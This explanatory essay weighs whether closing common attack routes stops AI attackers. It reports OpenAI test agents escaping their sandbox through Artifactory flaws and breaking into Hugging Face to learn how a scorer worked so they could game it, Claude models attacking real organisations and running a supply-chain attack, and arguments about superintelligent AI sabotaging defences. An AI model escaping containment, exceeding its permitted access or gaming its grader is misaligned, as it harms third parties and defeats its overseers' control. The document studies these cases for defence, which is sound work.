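Automation makes it less likely that closing one login page will divert an attacker to another victim, because a program that scans the whole internet tries every open login page anyway. If the owners of half the 600 firewalls had added a second factor, the attacker would probably have got into about 300.

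Exploring a network after entry takes more work. If the attacker had time to explore only 20 networks, they would still explore 20 with access to 300 instead of 600. Closing the route could therefore halve the number of compromised firewalls without reducing the number of serious intrusions. If AI automated the later work too, the attacker could explore every network, and preventing half the entries would halve the serious intrusions.

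### How OpenAI's agents replaced a closed route

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, able to take long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure what the models could do without them.

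The agents could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI, on 26 June the agents used a credential shared by many test environments and a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to take administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down on 4 July, and staff discovered the intrusion on 5 July.

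Over that day and the next, staff rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

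The agents took longer to regain administrator control. Their attempts failed until 13 July, when they used another unknown flaw. The repairs therefore delayed the agents' access to the internet by less than two days and their takeover of the server by about a week. Defenders could use a week to look for intruders, but OpenAI didn't know the agents were still attacking.

| Date in July | What the agents gained | Kind of route |
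|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Internet access | Previously unknown flaw in Artifactory |
| 9 | Control of an outside company's test application | Application that required no login |
| 9–10 | Use of accounts at Hugging Face and another service | Credentials exposed in public |
| 11–12 | Control of Hugging Face servers | Flaws that agents found in Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | Administrator control of Artifactory | Another previously unknown flaw |
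| 19 | Control of a machine running Artifactory | Recently published flaw in Linux |
| 19 | Administrator control of Artifactory again | Key left over from the earlier intrusion |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They found 14 of its users' credentials in a public dataset, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

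The agents could find new flaws, but they also used easier routes: leaked credentials, an application with no login and a published Linux flaw. Closing these routes would have removed some of their shortcuts. It might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because anyone can open an account there, and an agent with internet access could have tried to do so.

The closure of 5–6 July is also an imperfect test of the advice to fix common routes first. Agents had discovered the June flaw themselves, so no list of known exploited flaws could have included it. The case is better evidence about what happens after any route closes. At least one capable attacker found a substitute in the same product.

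That may have been partly because OpenAI blocked particular functions but left the agents connected to a complicated server. The agents used at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between 26 June and 13 July, so fixing each flaw after discovering it would have kept OpenAI permanently behind them. On 20 July OpenAI cut the agents off from Artifactory, and it later removed the product from that environment. This is closer to reducing the attack surface, which Woods and Seymour's review ranked first. Nobody knows whether the agents would have got around the stricter arrangement, because OpenAI also stopped the test and shut down the research model.

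The second intrusion on 19 July relied on a stolen signing key that an earlier one had left in readable storage. Agents running a different model found the key and used it to make themselves administrators. Fixing the flaw that had exposed the key would not have stopped them, just as patching GeoServer would not have removed intruders who were already inside. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes the same problem in its experiments, where one AI model built on another's progress. RAND warns that agents may be able to exploit a partly patched system faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest.

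Many of the agents' attempts failed. OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection to the internet, and Hugging Face's permissions stopped some agents from reading more of its data. One agent planted a malicious software image in Artifactory, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. OpenAI's report doesn't count the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

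The agents also had advantages that an outside attacker would lack. They started inside OpenAI's network, and the research model had trained during a period when agents were already using Artifactory to reach the internet, so it may have learned to look there for a way out.

### Basic routes in other AI intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during six of 141,006 test runs. The models had instructions to break into simulated targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The usual safeguards against misuse were off in these tests too.

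Most of the entry routes were basic, such as weak passwords, services that required no login, credentials on an exposed page and a well-known type of flaw in a web application. Anthropic says that Claude didn't find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. Ordinary precautions would have closed these routes, but the incidents don't show what the models would have tried next.

The exception was an attack through the software supply chain, the outside code that organisations install and trust. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used the scanner's credentials to get further into the company's systems. The company couldn't have prevented this by patching a flaw, though isolating the scanner more strictly might have limited the damage. The attack may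 not be an isolated case, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later disclosed that Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during AISI's own testing.

In the other two incidents, the models switched targets. In one, models in four runs couldn't reach the simulated company, so they attacked a real one with the same name. In the other, a model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. Six runs in 141,006 is not a success rate for attacks on real companies, because the runs had simulated targets and most of them probably never tried to attack anyone else.

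In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Claude did most of the work, largely with publicly available tools. It searched the targets' systems for flaws and used stolen credentials to get further in, but it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. Anthropic didn't publicly identify the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether patches existed for them. They also can't tell whether the organisations that weren't compromised had closed more attack routes than the others or were just lucky.

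### Tests on undefended networks

AISI tests attack skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. Its main range has about 20 machines and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which was released before Mythos 5, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

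AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the main range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the main range in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole simulation.

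These networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. This was still true in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's accounts of the results don't give each machine's patch level, but the attack depends on weaknesses the designers deliberately left open. It also begins after the attacker has access to the network, so the ranges don't test controls on initial access, such as a second factor on a remote login.

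The ranges are therefore good evidence of what a model can do inside a neglected network, but they provide little evidence about whether closing a route would stop it. AISI similarly limits its conclusion, saying that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

AISI could make the ranges more informative by patching a weakness that every successful run had used and running the test again. If the success rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent, half of the blocked attacks would have succeeded by another route, so d, the measure of displacement in the earlier formula, would be 0.5. The test would need far more than ten runs, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent.

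Researchers have begun to add defences to tests of AI attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on ranges without active defenders. It proposes adding AI defenders that watch for intrusions and close routes during the attack. RAND also argues that tests should include active defenders.

AISI asked several models to look for weaknesses in a more realistic target, its own research platform. The models found a misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit only by combining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A national list of exploited flaws can't cover a mistake in one organisation's settings, so following the list would have left this route open. But the models were working for the defenders, and the exercise doesn't show how often an outside attacker would find such a route.

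### Skill, persistence and numbers

One reading of these cases is that weak and strong attackers both use easy routes, but closing those routes stops only the weak ones. The first claim has good support. OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials even though they could find new flaws, and Claude got in with weak passwords. Allodi and colleagues' theory that attackers avoid unnecessary work would predict this.

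The second half depends mainly on comparing the FortiGate attacker with OpenAI's agents, but they differed in their goals as well as their skill. The FortiGate attacker would accept almost any victim, so it made sense to leave a patched one alone. Most of OpenAI's agents were looking for particular information. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a review of the agents' logs by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting illegitimate answers. Breaking into an easier company would not have given them that information.

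A skilled criminal who only wanted money might have given up on a patched server just as quickly. The Claude model that scanned 9,000 targets also moved to an easier victim when it couldn't reach the first. Some of the difference between the two main cases may therefore come from whether the attacker was opportunistic or targeted, which also varies among human attackers.

OpenAI's agents were also unusually persistent. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on difficult problems, and it gave some agents far more computing time than its customers can use. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in Artifactory. Agents that could spend longer reasoning were more likely to join the board. When agents couldn't complete a task in the intended way, they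 apparently looked for another way, which is a form of displacement.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's ranges and found that there, too, models got further with more computing time, with no sign of levelling off. The failure of an attack with little computing time is therefore weak evidence that the defence would hold against the same model with more.

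The agents could also share what they learned. According to Forlini, about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way around a closed route, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent, and that agent could tell the rest. Agents running the same model tend to have the same ideas, so the true chance would be lower. Even so, a defence that stops nearly every individual attempt could fail against a large group that cooperates.

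Skill mattered too. The FortiGate attacker couldn't adapt an exploit that failed, and no one could have found a new flaw in Artifactory through persistence alone. But low-skilled attackers may not stay so limited. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks.

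### Closed routes that stay out of the news

Capable attackers probably get around closed routes less often than they do in the published cases. If OpenAI's repairs of 5–6 July had held, there would have been no attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might never have published a report about agents that tried to get out and failed.

This bias can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that capable AI attackers encounter a closed route 200 times. The closure stops them 180 times, and they find another way in 20 times. If companies publish all 20 successes but only one in 20 of the failures, the public will see 20 successes and nine failures. Attackers would appear to get around closed routes 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 10 per cent. No one has published the real numbers.

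The evidence from the FortiGate campaign is probably biased in the opposite direction, and may make patching look more effective against criminals with AI tools than it usually is. AWS could read about the attacker's failures only because the attacker left the notes unprotected. Attackers who protect their files better may also be better at adapting exploits, and their successes are less likely to come to light.

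Victims' reports wouldn't correct either bias. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face did detect its attacker, but establishing that the attacker was a group of AI agents required OpenAI's records.

Outside checks of the main case are also incomplete. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which began after the repairs. It also brought in other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the public account of which routes were closed, and how thoroughly, comes from OpenAI itself.

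A single case is enough to show that a capable attacker can replace a closed route within two days. Estimating how often this happens would require counting failed attempts. AI companies could do this from their test logs by recording each time an agent meets a closed route and whether it later gets in another way. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents by the day after it began its review, so searching logs on this scale seems feasible.

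## Whether the findings carry over to a far more capable attacker

Nobody has data on attacks by an AI far more capable than today's. Any answer to whether closing the most exploited routes would help against such an attacker has to rely on arguments, simple models and evidence about how many software flaws remain to be found.

### The attacker needs only one route

Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* makes the usual pessimistic argument that defenders must fix every flaw an attacker could reach, while the attacker has to find only one they missed. Atkinson is chief information security officer at the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and he was describing the attackers of 2026. The argument is weaker than it seems against them, because many know only a few ways in and give up when those fail. Atkinson himself still advises organisations to prioritise,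 by first patching the flaws that attackers are using and can reach, and by deciding explicitly which flaws they won't patch yet.

The argument is more worrying when the attacker is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every intellectual task. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, in one ending, such an AI kills nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the AI's attacks could well fail. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could think of. In computer security, that would mean the attacker would probably use a route missing from any list of common ones, since such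 a list contains only what past attackers thought of.

Atkinson's version of the argument has an answer in principle, which is to close every route, but Demski's has none, because no list can include a route that nobody has imagined. Demski's version counts equally against every defence, though, so it doesn't show that closing common routes is a worse use of effort than other defences. It also depends on there always being some route to find, and even a very clever attacker can't exploit a flaw that a program doesn't have. How many routes would remain after a serious effort to close them is partly an empirical question.

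### Buterin's case for the defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects very few software flaws to remain. He accepts that a superintelligent bug finder would discover many flaws if only attackers had it. But he argues that if developers have similar tools, they can check every code change before release, which leaves attackers nothing to find. He also expects more use of sandboxing, which confines a program so that breaking into it gives access to little else.

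Buterin supports this with a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code. The chart is weak evidence because it came from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes the best available security techniques, which few organisations use. He concedes that he is more optimistic than most experts.

He also allows two exceptions. Some flaws arise because people can't specify exactly what they want software to do, and some software isn't critical enough for anyone to put security ahead of new features. Buterin thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. But the second probably covers much of the ordinary business software behind the breaches that Verizon and the insurers count, so break-ins at ordinary firms could continue even if he is right about power grids.

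In discussing biological weapons, Buterin adds that defences needn't be perfect to be useful. An AI that already has a powerful position would risk losing it in a failed attack, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it. The same reasoning could apply to hacking, in which case defenders would need to do much less than close every route.

Most of the replies concern who would have the best tools. Buterin says that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo expects this to happen, because the leading AI companies would merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. He fears that even a six-month lead would be too much, since the stronger AI could think of a strategy that the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. Demski points out that, in the scenario, AIs allied with the attacker would develop the defensive technology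 and could deliberately do the work badly.

Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested testing for such sabotage by having human experts draw up their own list of the best defensive ideas. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could convince enough of their colleagues. Davidson also thought a six-month lag might be tolerable, because building physical infrastructure takes years. That argument seems stronger for an attack that needs factories and drones than for hacking, which can begin as soon as the attacker has a working exploit.

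Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, objected that people seldom build defences in advance, even when they could. The patching record supports him. US federal agencies were legally required to fix a list of flaws by set deadlines, but they missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws.

### What has limited human attackers

The evidence that closing attack routes helps is about attackers who had limited skill, had easier victims elsewhere and often had reason to avoid getting caught. A far more capable attacker might still have some of these limits.

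A far more capable attacker would almost certainly not be limited by a shortage of skill. The cost of building exploits, which in Allodi and colleagues' theory leads attackers to ignore most flaws, would then hardly matter. Costs are already falling. According to Atkinson, the seven automated systems in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, searched more than 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at about $152 per completed task. If attackers could exploit any flaw at a similar cost, the finding that they have tried only about 6 per cent of published flaws would be little help in predicting which ones they will try next.

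Whether easier victims would distract the attacker depends on what it wants, as with the FortiGate criminal and OpenAI's agents. An attacker with enough computing power to attack everyone at once wouldn't need to choose between victims, so an organisation would gain nothing from being harder to break into than its neighbours. Closing a route would also be less likely to divert the attacker to someone else, as is already true of automated scans for open login pages.

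The effect of fear of detection is the hardest to predict. A more capable attacker might leave fewer traces, and one that didn't care about being shut down wouldn't be deterred. But an AI that needs people to keep running it could be shut down for good after one clumsy attempt. That risk deters it only if people act on the warnings they get. The agency in the GeoServer case missed an alert for two weeks, and OpenAI's staff saw one and let the test continue.

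### Ten routes into one organisation

A simple example shows how much depends on these differences. Suppose an organisation has ten open routes, and the attacker's chance of success on each is independent of the others. The attacker gets in unless every route fails:

chance of compromise = 1 − (chance that route 1 fails × chance that route 2 fails × … × chance that route 10 fails)

A human-level attacker might succeed with probability 0.3 on each of the three common routes and 0.02 on each of the other seven. The probability that all ten fail is 0.7³ × 0.98⁷, or 0.30, so the chance of compromise is 70 per cent. Closing the three common routes reduces that chance to 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13 per cent.

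Suppose a far more capable attacker succeeds with probability 0.9 on each of the three common routes and 0.5 on each of the other seven. With all ten routes open, the chance of compromise is 1 − 0.1³ × 0.5⁷, which is over 99.9 per cent. Closing the three common routes lowers it only to 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99.2 per cent.

This assumes that the attacker can try every route at no risk. Suppose instead that it tries them one at a time, easiest first, and that each failure carries a 30 per cent chance of detection, which ends the attack. At each step:

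chance of compromise = p + (1 − p) × 0.7 × (chance of compromise by the routes still untried)

Here p, the chance of success on the next route, is 0.5 for each harder route and 0.9 for each common one. With only the seven harder routes open, half of the attempts succeed on the first route, and 35 per cent (0.5 × 0.7) fail unnoticed and go on to the next. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + … + 0.35⁶), or 77 per cent. With all ten open and the three common routes tried first, only 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7) fail unnoticed on each common route. The chance of success on one of those three is 0.9 × (1 + 0.07 + 0.07²), or 96.7 per cent, and the harder routes add almost nothing.

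| Attacker | All ten routes open | Three common routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level, no risk of detection | 70% | 13% |
| Human-level, 30% risk after each failure | 53% | 6% |
| Far more capable, no risk of detection | over 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Far more capable, 30% risk after each failure | 97% | 77% |

With detection, closing the common routes lowers the stronger attacker's chance of compromising the organisation by about 20 percentage points, because the attacker now has to fail more often before it succeeds. Monitoring is also much more useful once the common routes are closed. Doubling the risk of detection to 60 per cent lowers the chance of compromise from 97 to 94 per cent with all ten routes open, but from 77 to 62 per cent with the common ones closed.

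All these probabilities are invented, and the result depends mainly on the 0.5. If the stronger attacker had only a 5 per cent chance on each of the seven harder routes, closing the common ones would lower the chance of compromise to 30 per cent even without detection. The weakest-link argument therefore holds only if the attacker has a good chance of success on the remaining routes, or a great many of them to try.

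### When routes are not independent

An organisation's attack routes aren't independent, because the same people configure and monitor them. Suppose the strong attacker's chance of success on each of the seven harder routes is 0.1 at the careful half of organisations and 0.9 at the careless half. The average is still 0.5. But once the common routes are closed, and with no risk of detection, the attacker gets into 52 per cent of the careful organisations and practically all of the careless ones. That is 76 per cent overall, compared with the earlier 99.2 per cent, which assumed independence. If careful organisations tend to be careful about everything, assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances and understates the value of closing the common routes.

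Other links between routes help the attacker. A password stolen through one route may give access to another, and an AI can learn from a failed attempt. It can also combine weaknesses that are harmless by themselves. Atkinson considers this ability what distinguishes Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed AISI's simulated attack. He points out that standard severity scores are assigned to each flaw separately, so they don't reflect the danger of the combination.

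Chaining flaws together greatly increases the number of possible routes. If any three flaws could be combined into a break-in, an organisation with ten minor flaws would have 120 possible chains. But a chain fails if any one of its links is missing. Fixing three of the ten flaws leaves only 35 chains, so closing 30 per cent of the flaws removes 71 per cent of the chains. Few real combinations would work, and the attacker needs only one of the remaining 35. Even so, fixing a flaw can be worth more against an attacker who needs several flaws than against one who needs a single flaw.

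### Are flaws sparse or dense?

The example also assumes there are only ten routes, while an attacker that can discover new flaws may find an eleventh. Fixing flaws then helps a lot if there are few to discover, but hardly at all if there are many. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and its developer finds and fixes 40. If an attacker had independently found one of the 50 at random, there would be an 80 per cent chance that the developer had already fixed it. If the program had 5,000 flaws, the same 40 fixes would give a chance of only 0.8 per cent.

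Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but researchers can measure how often two people find the same one. Frequent rediscovery suggests that there are few flaws left to find. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 RAND estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year. If that rate held, more than half of them would still be secret after ten years.

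Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the rate much higher, at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, using records of flaws in products such as web browsers and Android. The two studies covered different flaws. People who stockpile exploits probably prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public bug records contain many that are easy to find. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to what a skilled human attacker holds in reserve. Neither figure is much of a guide to an AI attacker, because both measure how often people find the same flaws.

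Researchers have also checked whether flaws become rarer as people fix them. Ozment and Schechter found in 2006 that reports of flaws in the older code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security audits, declined over the years. Lbath and colleagues note that other research found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software. The OpenBSD result was more hopeful because it suggested that a determined team could reduce the number of flaws left to find.

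Then Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Atkinson describes it as a long-known type of arithmetic error in code that handles network connections. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine but not take it over, so it wasn't a route to compromise. But it shows that fewer reports don't necessarily mean few flaws remain. The auditors may only have run out of flaws they were able to see.

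Firefox provides a more direct comparison. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and new code brings new flaws, but two versions' worth of changes are unlikely to have introduced most of the 271. The search with the weaker model had apparently missed many flaws that the stronger one could find.

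Public records are consistent with this. Lbath and colleagues find that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that people reported severe flaws at least ten years old in widely used code several times more often than before. The increase could last, or it could end soon, once old code has been searched. Developers could find out which by searching the same code repeatedly with one model until it finds nothing new, then switching to a better model. If the better model finds very little, the flaws are probably sparse. If it finds ten times as many, as in Firefox, fixing the flaws that defenders can find will still leave others that a more capable attacker can find.

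### Do different AIs find the same flaws?

Fixing flaws also works better if the defender's AI tends to find the ones the attacker's AI would find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheaper models on code in which other AI systems had already found real flaws. A model got credit only for identifying the same flaw, not just the right file or type of error. Together the models rediscovered most of the flaws, though no single run did. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and spreading the runs across different models found even more, because the flaws they missed only partly overlapped.

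This is encouraging for defenders who can afford to scan repeatedly with several models. But an attacker can do the same, and needs only one flaw that the defenders' scans all missed.

Repeated runs are also less independent than they look. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran identical scans five times and compared the results with flaws found by Snyk's own scanning software. Of the 158 known flaws that models matched at least once, 134 appeared in all five runs. Only 14 per cent of the models' additional reports appeared in all five, and half appeared in just one. Some of these are probably false alarms, but any real flaws among them would be easy for a defender to miss and for an attacker to find by luck.

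For a far more capable attacker, it matters most whether weaker models can find the flaws that a stronger one has found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested this with six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, even though the researchers told the models which file to search. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and according to the study, public evidence can't separate a model's ability from the tools and computing time it had. If the gap is real, a defender with last year's model would miss many of the flaws that this year's best model could exploit.

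Anthropic believes it is becoming more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish the serious flaws it reports to developers after 30 days instead of 90, and all others after 45. The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. A participant on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) also raised the possibility that AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so a secret flaw discussed with a chatbot might reach the next person who asks.

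When flaws are rediscovered more often, leaving a reported flaw unfixed is riskier, but each fix is also more valuable because it is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. That benefit depends on developers writing the fixes.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that maintain critical software early access to Mythos Preview. It also uses its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this scanning:

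| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports may have been wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review. Confirmed flaws also wait to be reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through the review process, which it attributes partly to limited capacity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate, so some candidates may not be real flaws.

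In May, Anthropic said that maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 per cent. It explained that most reports were recent, that some fixes had probably gone unnoticed and that maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to slow down. New reports keep the percentage low, so the similar figure in November doesn't mean that fixing has stalled. But recent reports can't fully explain the low percentage, because Anthropic is still holding some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, according to Help Net Security.

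Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release in detail. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Neither source explains why the dashboard gives 629, though the ledger's labels may lag behind. The number of flaws labelled as duplicates jumped from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, which would be the best evidence yet that rediscovery is common. But Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so the jump may mostly reflect when someone applied the labels.

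VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, far below the 6 per cent for published flaws generally, although attackers have had years to exploit most of the older ones. Atkinson reports an analysis by FIRST, the organisation that runs EPSS, in which only about 7 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were either in the KEV catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10 per cent. The amount of urgent patching had stayed almost flat while disclosures surged. That is good news about current attackers, but KEV and EPSS both reflect those attackers' habits. A far more capable attacker might find uses for much of the other 93 per cent.

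### Can defenders get there first?

A company that writes its own software has advantages in defending it. It has the source code, can scan it before anyone else sees it and doesn't need a volunteer's permission to change it. Anthropic reports that customers of its scanning service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and says they were faster than open-source projects mainly because they were changing their own code. In a survey reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, some Glasswing partners said they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The article doesn't report how many they fixed.

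AI can also write patches. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge produced patches for 11 of the 18 real flaws they found. Someone still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else. Maintainers also have to check the reports of flaws, and time spent on false alarms can delay important fixes. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess.

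Users then have to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for software on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines, and another study in which about 7 per cent of security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. Atkinson expects AI to do this faster than organisations can install updates. If so, fixing a flaw that nobody else knew about could briefly make organisations that are slow to update less safe. So far, though, Lbath and colleagues have found no noticeable change in the public data on the time between disclosure and attack.

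These steps multiply:

share of the attacker's flaws removed = share that defenders also find × share of those they fix × share of machines with the fix installed in time

Suppose defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws that the attacker would find, and users install 90 per cent of the fixes in time. If developers fix only 12 per cent of what defenders find, as in Anthropic's open-source figures, about 9 per cent of the flaws the attacker would find are removed. If developers fix everything, the share rises to 72 per cent. But if the attacker's model is so much better that defenders find only a third of the flaws it finds, as GPT-5.5 did in the small Mythos test, the share is 30 per cent even if developers fix everything. Slow repair is therefore the main obstacle against an attacker of similar ability. Faster patching helps less against a far more capable attacker, because the main obstacle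 is then the flaws that defenders can't find.

Isolation can limit the harm from undiscovered flaws, because an attacker gains little from a flaw in a program that can't reach anything valuable. Buterin's sandboxing works this way, and Atkinson recommends dividing systems into compartments so that a break-in can't spread. When Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI-driven bug finding, established secure design practices had the best support, and responses that depend on AI had been measured the least. Secure design practices such as isolation lower the attacker's chance on many routes at once, which the ten-route example shows is necessary, but the reduction has to be large. Without detection, cutting the strong attacker's chance on each of the seven remaining routes from 50 to 25 per cent still leaves an 87 per cent chance of compromise.
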